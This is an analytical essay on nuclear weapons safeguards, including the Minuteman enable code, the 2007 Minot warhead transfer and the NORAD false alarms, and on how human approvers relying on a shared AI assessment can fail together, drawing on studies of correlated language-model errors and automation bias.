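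Custody of the codes is just as important. Couriers deliver them by hand, two-person teams guard them, and the safes that hold them rarely leave a base, a command post or a submarine. The authentication is strong because the sender and the receiver got their secrets through a channel that an enemy on the radio link cannot access.

A conventional force would find most of this hard to copy. It gives many orders a day, changes its targets as the battle moves, and expects to lose equipment. Each drone that comes down in enemy territory may carry secrets, so each code would have to cover only a small batch of drones and change often. The force would have to send new codes by radio to machines already in the field, and protect those transmissions with keys that the enemy had not captured from a downed drone.

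## How well have the nuclear safeguards worked?

No unauthorized or accidental nuclear explosion is known to have occurred since 1945, even though nuclear-armed states have handled tens of thousands of warheads, flown bombers on alert and lived through several false warnings of attack. This record is an achievement, but it is weaker evidence of how safe the weapons were than one might expect.

### A clean record and rare events

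If the chance of an unauthorized detonation somewhere in the world had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. At 3.7% a year, the chance would have been about 5%. The absence of an unauthorized detonation is therefore evidence against a very dangerous system, but we can't use it to tell a system that fails once a century from one that fails once in ten thousand years.

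The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the risk changed as designers improved the weapons. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina, and several safety switches apparently failed on one of its bombs. The New Atlantis (2008) quotes Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, recalling that the arming mechanism had six or seven steps and "went through all but one". Because the bomb did not detonate, a count of detonations treats the accident as a success. A clean record may also mean that hardly anyone tried to misuse a weapon, in which case the locks deserve only part of the credit.

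There is even less evidence about the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Without real launch orders to study, nobody knows how often a valid one would fail. Conventional forces have more experience of that failure, for example in Bosnia, where air strikes needed the consent of both the United Nations and NATO.

### When "always" won

Declassified papers and participants' recollections are better evidence of how well the safeguards worked than the absence of explosions. They include several cases in which American leaders or commanders weakened protection against unauthorized use to keep the weapons ready.

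In 1950 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, still had legal custody of American atomic bombs, so that the military could not take them without an order. Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, worried that he might wake up one morning to find Washington destroyed. In an interview decades later, he recalled sending somebody to talk to the man who held the key to the bombs. LeMay intended to take them in such an emergency, and the two men had an understanding. He never had to act on it, but their private agreement had already removed the check that the custodian was supposed to provide.

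In 1957, President Dwight Eisenhower made a similar arrangement official by delegating authority in advance to certain commanders, for use if they could not reach him. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, later said that the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. He said the admiral in charge had passed the authority down to the next level of command, which regularly lost contact with Hawaii. An exception meant for the destruction of Washington could therefore apply during an ordinary radio outage.

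President Kennedy left these instructions in place, and President Johnson approved a similar set in 1964. Until October 1968, the United States also had a plan for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared in an attack on the country. The plan applied even if the attack was conventional, and regardless of who had carried it out. Johnson replaced it with a limited response against whichever country was responsible.

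The secrecy made outside scrutiny almost impossible. As late as 1976, a retired vice admiral told Congress that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons. The government did not confirm the delegation until 1998. The Clinton administration reportedly rolled the practice back around 1993, but outsiders do not know how much of it, if any, remains.

Coded locks were also installed late. In 1974, a decade after the NATO program was due to be finished, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that a variety of tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons for the battlefield, still had no PALs. Some may have been outside NATO, where Kennedy's order did not apply. The military equipped the remaining weapons within about two years, which suggests that the obstacle had not been mainly technical.

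### The all-zero code

The Minuteman missile had a lock, but it is disputed whether the lock, which may not have kept out the missile's own crews, was an effective safeguard against an unauthorized launch. Crews must "enable" a missile before they can launch it, a step that an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a scholar of nuclear command, said that until 1977 the code for this step was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. He said Strategic Air Command worried more about delays to a genuine launch than about an unauthorized one.

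The military denied this to Congress, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) responded by citing old technical manuals. The 1973 manual has the eight code switches set to zero "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The 1978 manual adds a step for the crew to enter an unlock code.

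The switch setting alone is weak evidence. The 1978 manual also gives a normal setting for the switches, at a time when crews did need a separate code, so the zeros could have been merely a resting position. SAC's own history for 1977 is stronger evidence. It describes a program to remove the enable code from the launch centers and send it with the launch order instead, so the crews must have had the code until then. The documents therefore support Blair on this point, which matters much more than whether the code was literally eight zeros.

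SAC withheld the code to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. It wanted to save money by cutting crew members, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, for years the code was in the room while the second officer was sometimes asleep.

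### Six warheads at Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile stored at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Technicians had to replace each missile's nuclear warhead with an inert payload before a B-52 carried it to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The bombers carried twelve missiles at a time, on two racks of six called pylons. A missile with an inert payload looks the same from outside as one with a nuclear warhead. To tell them apart, somebody has to shine a flashlight through a small window and read a label.

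The official inquiry, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, traces the error to a schedule change. Maintenance staff decided to prepare a different pylon from the one planned, but nobody corrected the slides that supervisors used in practice. One of the two pylons on the slides still carried six nuclear warheads.

On the morning of August 29, a crew opened the shelter that held the pylon. Two people should have checked every missile inside before anyone did anything else, but the whole crew apparently went in together and the driver started hooking up the trailer. One airman, who had seen nobody with a flashlight, asked whether the pylon was "good to go", and a colleague said it was. The pylon left about 22 minutes after the shelter opened, although a proper check takes about 45 minutes, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear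 Weapons* (2008). Nobody noticed that the pylon also lacked the paper signs that marked an inert load.

The tow drivers were supposed to verify the payloads themselves, but neither did. The driver of the other pylon admitted skipping the step because he was sure his load was inert, which it was.

When a supervisor phoned the maintenance bay, its chief warned him that this pylon had never been prepared and was not ready to move. He then called the crew's leader, who told him he was looking at the wrong schedule. The supervisor checked another schedule and notes on a whiteboard, and decided that the leader was right. The notes were a poor check, because they came from a meeting that had used the faulty slides. He never called the bay chief back, and Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had.

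The munitions control center's software listed the pylon as nuclear, but the controller approved the move without checking it. He testified that nobody had trained him to check. The last chance to catch the error came the next morning, when the B-52's radar navigator was supposed to inspect all twelve missiles. The navigator looked at only one, on the inert pylon, and later described being trained to do only spot checks. Barksdale had sent the minimum crew, which left no second qualified navigator to share the inspection.

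The aircraft spent the night at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. It took off at 8:40 a.m. on August 30 and then stood at Barksdale for about nine hours, again without the extra guards. That evening a Barksdale ground crew, who also expected inert missiles, followed the checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads.

Accounts differ on how many checks had failed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007) lists five procedural errors. *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, an Air University study by Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), counts six mistakes. They also disagree with the Defense Science Board about whether the aircraft's crew chief had to verify the payloads. Some crews told the Board that they had not taken "verify" to mean physically looking.

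### Can more checkers make a system less safe?

The political scientist Scott Sagan had offered an explanation for this kind of failure three years earlier. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that more guards may produce less security.

Adding a second inspector can make checking less reliable if each inspector relaxes because somebody else is also checking. Sagan called this "social shirking". The usual case for redundancy relies on multiplying error rates. If one inspector misses one fault in ten, two working independently should both miss only one in a hundred. But if each relaxes and misses four in ten, the pair will miss sixteen in a hundred, which is worse than one careful inspector alone. Sagan also warned of overcompensation, in which an organization that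 feels well protected takes greater risks, and of common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that do not affect each other, and thought the problem arose in almost any system that assigns people to safety or security tasks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show only that the argument is coherent, because the modeler chooses how much the guards relax.

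Minot provides some evidence of shirking. Raaberg found that in the munitions squadron "they all assumed the other was doing their job". Some drivers routinely skipped their own check if they had confirmed that the shelter crew had done one, so only one inspection took place instead of two. But shirking explains only part of the failure. The driver who was sure that his load was inert was relying on his own belief, not on a colleague's diligence. The case also doesn't show that fewer checks would have worked better.

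Air Force leaders replied that the system as a whole had worked. At a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), they testified that there had never been an unsafe condition and that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. Senator Carl Levin asked whether the pilots had known what they were carrying, which they had not.

The better argument for the layers is technical. According to Raaberg, the crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, never turned on their electrical power after takeoff, and did not compromise any codes. A later incident, in which members of a missile crew fell asleep when they should have been watching a container of launch codes, also supports this argument. The Air Force said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the codes stayed in locked containers behind a guarded entrance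 and that newer codes had already replaced them.

A thief can't use an expired code, even if the crew is asleep. At Minot, by contrast, most of the failed checks relied on someone taking the trouble to look at a load that everybody believed was harmless. The locks prevented a launch, but they couldn't be used to locate the warheads. In an emergency, the crew could have dropped the missiles to save the aircraft without knowing that they contained plutonium.

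### How the rules decayed

The Pentagon's briefers called Minot an isolated incident and the procedures sound. The Defense Science Board instead described problems that had grown for more than a decade, as crews and the Air Force took shortcuts that saved work and for years did no harm. To save time, crews had begun hooking up trailers during the inspection. A single sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones around inert missiles. The Air Force had also stopped having crews check serial numbers and sign a form whenever a bomber weapon changed hands, though it kept that practice for the warheads of land-based missiles, which travel off base.

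A similar mistake happened outside the bomber force. In 2006 a military warehouse in Utah sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles, without warheads, instead of helicopter batteries. According to Spencer and colleagues, staff had received the container without opening it. When its barcode would not scan, they picked a stock number that happened to belong to a battery. The base that had shipped the parts to Utah never asked why no receipt came back.

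Inspections gave little warning of the error. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. Barksdale's wing had a worse record, yet its ground crew caught the error. The most useful warning came from a small surprise test on June 25, 2007, in which a two-person team at Minot failed the check that would have found the warheads. The sergeant on that team had the same role on August 29.

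The people at Minot did not think they were handling nuclear weapons, so they were not knowingly reckless with them. Their check was slow and almost always confirmed what they already believed, and they gradually stopped doing it. An officer who has to approve a long series of machine-generated orders, nearly all of them sound, would also be tempted to stop checking, and adding a second officer might only lead each to rely on the other.

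Both Raaberg and the Defense Science Board recommended storing nuclear and inert missiles in separate buildings, a remedy that depends less on vigilance. A conventional force could similarly keep live weapons and live orders on different systems from those it uses for exercises. But it cannot separate true target reports from false ones this way before somebody checks them.

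## Why can two approvers fail together when they rely on the same AI?

If each approver wrongly consents to one in ten requests that should be refused, requiring both to consent cuts the rate to one in a hundred, but only if their mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same AI-generated assessment, and it contains an error that neither can see, both will probably consent to a request they should refuse. A single fault that defeats both checks in this way is called a common-mode failure.

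### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Let c be the chance that the shared input is convincingly wrong, so that everyone who relies on it consents. Let q be each person's own chance of a slip the rest of the time. The chance that both wrongly consent is then

c + (1 − c)q²

and with n approvers the exponent becomes n. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same formula for groups of AI models.

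A fair comparison with the independent pair holds each person's total error at 10%. If c is 5%, q must be about 5.3%, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is roughly 0.10. The joint error is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%. The second approver roughly halves the error, whereas an independent one would cut it by nine-tenths, and adding more approvers barely reduces it further.

| Approvers | All wrongly consent, independent errors | All wrongly consent, c = 5% |
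|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* calls the calculation in the last row (five checkers, one error in 100,000) a tempting assumption that the Minot flight proved wrong.

Training the approvers lowers q but not c. Halving q would cut the joint error only from 5.3% to 5.1%, while halving c would cut it to about 2.8%.

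The AI's overall accuracy doesn't determine c, because c covers only the requests that the approvers should refuse. If the same AI also proposes the targets, many of those requests exist because it was already wrong about them. An AI that is right 95% of the time could therefore have a c well above 5%.

### What two approvers can share

Two people can sit in different buildings, at different screens, and still depend on one component somewhere behind those screens.

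| Shared element | How it can mislead both people | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A decoy or a reflection gives everyone the same false reading | A sensor that detects a different physical effect |
| Data | Planted reports, an old map or test data enter a common database | Records from another source, with their origin marked |
| Model | The software misclassifies an object the same way every time | A method that errs on different cases |
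| Summary | The text leaves out a doubt or a contrary report | The evidence behind the summary |
| Interface | The ranking or coloring makes a weak case look strong | A different display, and a way to ask for what it omits |

Separate sources of information don't protect against a fault in a later step that both approvers rely on. If a single program turns the readings from ten independent sensors into a paragraph that both approvers read, the approvers have only one source of information. The American missile warning system had this weakness long before anyone considered adding a language model to it.

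### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a large Soviet attack. Technicians had been testing the computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false data appeared simultaneously at Strategic Air Command headquarters and in the Pentagon's command center. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard.

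The system had worked as designed. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explains that it automatically sent such warnings to command centers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. An officer who called another center to compare screens might have reached someone looking at the same simulation.

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, a faulty chip. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

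At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no launches but also could not see what their own equipment was transmitting. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The numbers were implausible and inconsistent only because the chip failed at random. The 1979 simulation had neither clue, since it was written to resemble an attack and every center received it. An AI-generated assessment would probably be more like the simulation, giving every reader the same coherent account.

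Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985 testimony, GAO, the congressional audit office, said the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments partly concern different things, since nobody was about to fire a missile but military precautions continued without a real threat. On June 3, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and SAC sent the crews back to their aircraft.

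The repairs separated parts of the warning system that its designers had connected. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a $16 million site where programmers could test software away from the live computers. NORAD also changed the format of the line checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Before the repairs, SAC's duty officer had to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors.

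### Two kinds of sensor

That comparison relied on pairing infrared satellites with ground radars. Requiring two such physically different kinds of sensor to agree is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud, for example, may look like a rocket flame to a satellite but gives a radar nothing to track.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a missile warning before ground radar could confirm it. On September 26, 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles and that he did not fully trust the system. Ground radars detected nothing in the following minutes. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high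 clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov's second source was his own idea of how a war would start. That idea had not come from the satellites, so their fault could not corrupt it. It helped him because the false report was implausible. If the satellites had falsely shown hundreds of launches, the same reasoning would have pointed toward reporting an attack.

Dual phenomenology is also limited because agreement between sensors establishes that an object exists and where it is going, but not what its owner intends. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and the projected path of one seemed to include the United States. The missiles were real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed them. This limit matters more in conventional war, where a radar and a camera may both detect a truck on a road without showing who is inside.

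The principle also protects only the steps before the sensor data are combined. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that US practice still requires at least two independent sensor systems to detect a threat before an alert. Software then combines the feeds, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner expect AI to take over more of that work. The 1979 simulation and the faulty chip both misled people even though the sensors were working, because the errors arose between the sensors and the people. An AI model that merges the readings would occupy the same position.

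### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A military could try to make the approvers' judgments independent again by buying each approver's AI assessment from a different company. The best public evidence on whether this works comes from studies of large language models, which write and assess text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors than others. But more accurate models also shared more errors,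 even when their makers and designs differed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked how the statements in each pair were logically related. The measure of interest was the "effective" number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

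All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time, which works out to 29 items with a shared wrong answer. Those 29 are dangerous for an approver because comparing the models would have revealed no disagreement.

Chen measured joint failure directly, with newer models. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), and all 18 models in a programming test failed on the same 5 of 63 problems (7.9%). On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was always right when there were options to choose from, but every model failed on ten of the questions when the options were removed. Asking an AI system what is happening in a satellite image is closer to asking a question without options.

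These percentages are not direct estimates of c. Models may fail on the same problem because it is hard, and if their wrong answers differ, the disagreement can alert the user. But models often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

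Whether two models share a maker is a poor guide to whether they will make the same errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs of models with different origins agreed on their errors 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% for pairs with a common origin. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditing model from another family did not reduce the errors it shared with the system it checked. Retraining one model from a different random starting point also helped little in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), adding the equivalent of only 0.11 of an independent judge.

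*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of the use of AI to write and test software, suggests that models from different vendors can make the same errors because vendors train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and evaluate their models with the same tests. In the research it covers, mixing vendors still helped, but less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

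All these results come from exam questions, grading and similar tasks. A military system that classifies radar tracks could have a higher or lower c, so its users would have to measure c themselves. Still, contracting with two suppliers is weak evidence that their systems give independent answers.

### Restoring independence

One approver could work from the AI summary while the other examined the images, intercepts or sensor readings behind it, much as SAC's duty officer did after 1980. The second approver would not have to be very good at this. Catching half of the convincing errors would cut the joint error in the earlier example from 5.3% to about 2.8%. Adding more approvers who read only the summary could not achieve that, no matter how many were added.

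The arrangement works only if the evidence reaches the approver through a route the AI does not control. If the system selects three of three hundred images to display, that selection largely determines the approver's judgment. The approver also needs the time and skill to interpret the evidence. Raw evidence does not help against a good decoy, which looks just as convincing in the original photograph.

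In a blind second review, the second approver records a decision before learning the first one's. This prevents deference to a senior colleague and makes it harder for either approver to rely on the other to catch mistakes, which was Sagan's worry about redundancy. But it does not change c if both have read the same assessment. The reviewer should also reach a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, since people tend to follow automated advice once they have it. This takes longer, and it is hard to arrange when the AI's recommendation is the only reason anyone is considering the target.

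The evidence on language models suggests choosing a differently built second model whose errors differ from the first's. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined forecasts from 15 models and found that the best weighting favored models whose errors differed from the rest, while individual accuracy hardly mattered. In the fact-checking experiment, the useful difference was between a model that tended not to give a definite answer and one that readily gave one.

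Average error rates describe ordinary cases, but an enemy will look for inputs that fool both models, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that tricks that fool one learned model often fool others. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that when commanders across a military rely on common AI designs, they lose some of the variety of thought that helps people notice deception and surprise. A simple check that uses no machine learning, such as whether a vehicle could have covered the reported distance in the time, may add more than another large model.

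A human source, such as a pilot, a forward observer or an agent on the ground, can notice things that no sensor feed contains. People's errors also seem to overlap less than models' errors do. On Kohli's measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions, while the AI panel scored between 2.2 and 2.5 on the same sets. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the annotators' majority view defined the right answer.

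A human observer's report may not be independent of the AI system's assessment. If the system has already used the report, an approver who receives both is seeing the same source twice. An observer told to look for a missile launcher at a particular farm may also be quicker to see one.

Organizational separation supports all four remedies. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who decide whether the country is under attack stay separate from those who direct the response. An AI decision-support system that identifies a threat and then proposes the strike against it combines the two jobs.

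Greater independence also makes the "always" side of the always/never dilemma harder to satisfy, because more sound requests are refused. Suppose each of two approvers wrongly refuses 10% of sound requests. If their errors are independent and both must consent, the force will turn down 19% of sound requests. Approvers who share a source tend to refuse the same requests, so they block fewer in total. A military under attack may not be willing to accept the additional refusals that come with independence.

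### Could a better shared system be worth it?

Independence is valuable only because it reduces joint error, and a very accurate shared system might reduce joint error further. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine sensor data, raise fewer false alarms and confirm real threats faster. If unaided officers would each consent to 25% of unsound requests, two of them working independently would both consent to 6.3%, compared with 5.3% for the pair with the shared AI.

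The comparison reverses if unaided officers are good. With q unchanged, the AI would have to bring c below about 0.7% to outperform two independent officers who each err 10% of the time. But few real pairs were fully independent. Before AI, two officers often heard the same staff briefing and looked at the same radar picture, so their c was also above zero. The comparison therefore depends on whether the AI's c is lower than that of the staff process it replaces.

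Although better models have been found to share more of their errors, they can still fail together less often because they make fewer errors. The counterargument therefore holds for a single decision.

Over a whole campaign, staff officers in different headquarters make different mistakes on different days. If every headquarters uses the same model, a flaw that makes it mistake one type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher will recur wherever that vehicle appears, until somebody notices. Two systems with the same average error can therefore differ greatly in the worst damage they do in an afternoon.

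Settling the question would require a direct trial in which one group of approvers uses the AI and another uses the existing staff process on the same cases. The cases would have to include unsound requests, some of them designed by people trying to fool the system. The main result would be how often every approver in a group consented to the same unsound request. The average correlation between pairs of approvers can't replace this measure because, as Chen shows, groups of three or more can have identical pairwise correlations but different rates of joint failure.

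The trial should also record wrongful refusals, how long each decision took, and whether people or models that erred gave the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a usable measure of these shared errors. It calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one of them is wrong.

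Such trials need to be large. To show with 95% confidence that both approvers would consent to fewer than 1% of unsound requests, a military would need to test about 300 of them without any receiving both approvals. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000, again with none approved by both. A substantial change to the model could alter its errors, and the old result would then no longer apply.

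## What do experiments show about people checking automated advice?

Adding a second person can greatly improve the checking of automated work or make no difference. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s, at first with airliner cockpits in mind, in experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and to miss what it does not flag. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, an officer makes a commission error by approving a strike because software has labeled a tractor a rocket launcher, even though the photograph shows a tractor.

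### Crews of one and crews of two

In *Automation bias and errors*, the psychologist Skitka (2000) tested whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. On a computer that imitated some of a pilot's work, they tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced when they needed to respond. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right.

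The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

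The co-pilot in these pairs was a weak check on the pilot, who pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for problems but also had to work through 75 multiplication questions, and so resembled a busy colleague in a command post more than an officer whose consent is required. Skitka did not measure how often each person checked the gauges, so the experiment can't show whether the partners relied on each other.

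Another experiment in the NASA report shows why a military that measured only overall accuracy might not notice the problem. Skitka gave the aid to half of 80 students. Those with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, and those without it to about 84. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while the others missed 0.18.

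The students seem to have made commission errors mainly because they did not look at the gauges. Skitka described an engine fire to 70 other students and gave them the computer's warning, the contradictory gauge readings, and the reliability of each. These students showed no overall preference for the computer and usually followed the more reliable source. This supports displaying contrary evidence beside a recommendation, although the staff of a real command post may not know how reliable each source is that day.

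### Relying on a partner

Later experiments in Berlin directly measured people's checking of automated advice. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey put 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. An automated system made 144 diagnoses, and the participants could verify each one by opening two readings. They also had two other tasks. Some believed they alone were responsible for checking the diagnoses, while the others believed that a partner was also checking them and that only the team's result would count.

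Participants who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner each checked about 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If each partner had checked 112, choosing independently, the pair would have covered about 137.

With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the second person. The automated system also never made a mistake, so the experiment could measure people's effort but not how many errors they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two partners together found no more than one person alone. Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. Sagan had predicted it among guards, calling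 it social shirking.

The loafing largely disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance. They then checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures than individuals did. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar but partial effect.

Holding people accountable may not be enough to make them check automated advice. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and imposed accountability on some of them, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but conscientiousness may explain all three. The Berlin participants, by contrast, expected someone to measure what each of them did. For a command post, this suggests recording which evidence each approver opened and reviewing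 that record with them, because a signature shows only that the approver consented.

People may also make less effort when their partner is a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked people to look for defects on circuit boards, in some cases after a robot had inspected them. According to Gizmodo, participants who believed a competent robot had already checked the boards spotted fewer defects. Officers who review an AI-generated target list could therefore rely on the software as well as on each other.

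### Seeing the first person's answer

The best evidence for a second checker comes from a simpler task. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched blurred images for a hidden letter E, a task that imitated the search for tumors in breast X-rays. The letter appeared in 10% of the images. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. The researchers counted a letter as found if either partner marked it, which resembles a rule under which either approver can stop a strike.

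Pairs found 71% of the letters, compared with 40% for individuals. Two people working independently at the individual rate would have found about 64% between them, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for individuals.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had missed every remaining letter. The second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with about 9 for the first inspectors, but in the last quarter they still found roughly as many letters as people working alone. Combined with the first inspectors' finds, this came to 67% of the letters, compared with 36% for individuals.

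Seeing the partner's answer did more harm in earlier work that Cymek reviews. Participants who had several tasks at once checked much less when they saw the results of a very reliable partner, while those who could not see the results kept up their effort. In a separate proofreading experiment, people spent less time and missed more errors when a reliable colleague had already read the document, but not when an unreliable one had.

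Workload may explain the difference, though Cymek notes that the experiments also differed in other ways. If workload is the reason, a second approver should not have to answer radios and write reports while checking. The image search also had a clear right answer, since an E is unmistakable once seen, whereas two officers may both misidentify a blurred vehicle.

Hospitals have the most experience with professionals double-checking work where mistakes can kill. In many hospitals, two nurses check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out the required double-check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second, as would typically happen when a nurse reads out the dose and asks a colleague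 to confirm it. Those influenced checks did not significantly reduce errors.

*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that the difference was large enough to matter clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent. The disappointing results may therefore reflect how hospitals carry out the check rather than the value of an independent one.

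A command post could easily repeat the hospitals' mistake by having one officer read the AI's recommendation aloud and ask the next to confirm it. Nurses can at least compare the drug with the doctor's original order, but an officer checking a target often has no equivalent record to check it against.

### Judging before seeing the advice

The usual way to use AI is to show its recommendation to a person, who then decides. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared this with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers applied both methods to more than 41,000 recorded decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. Separate judgment was more accurate in all ten, by an average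 of 4.45 percentage points.

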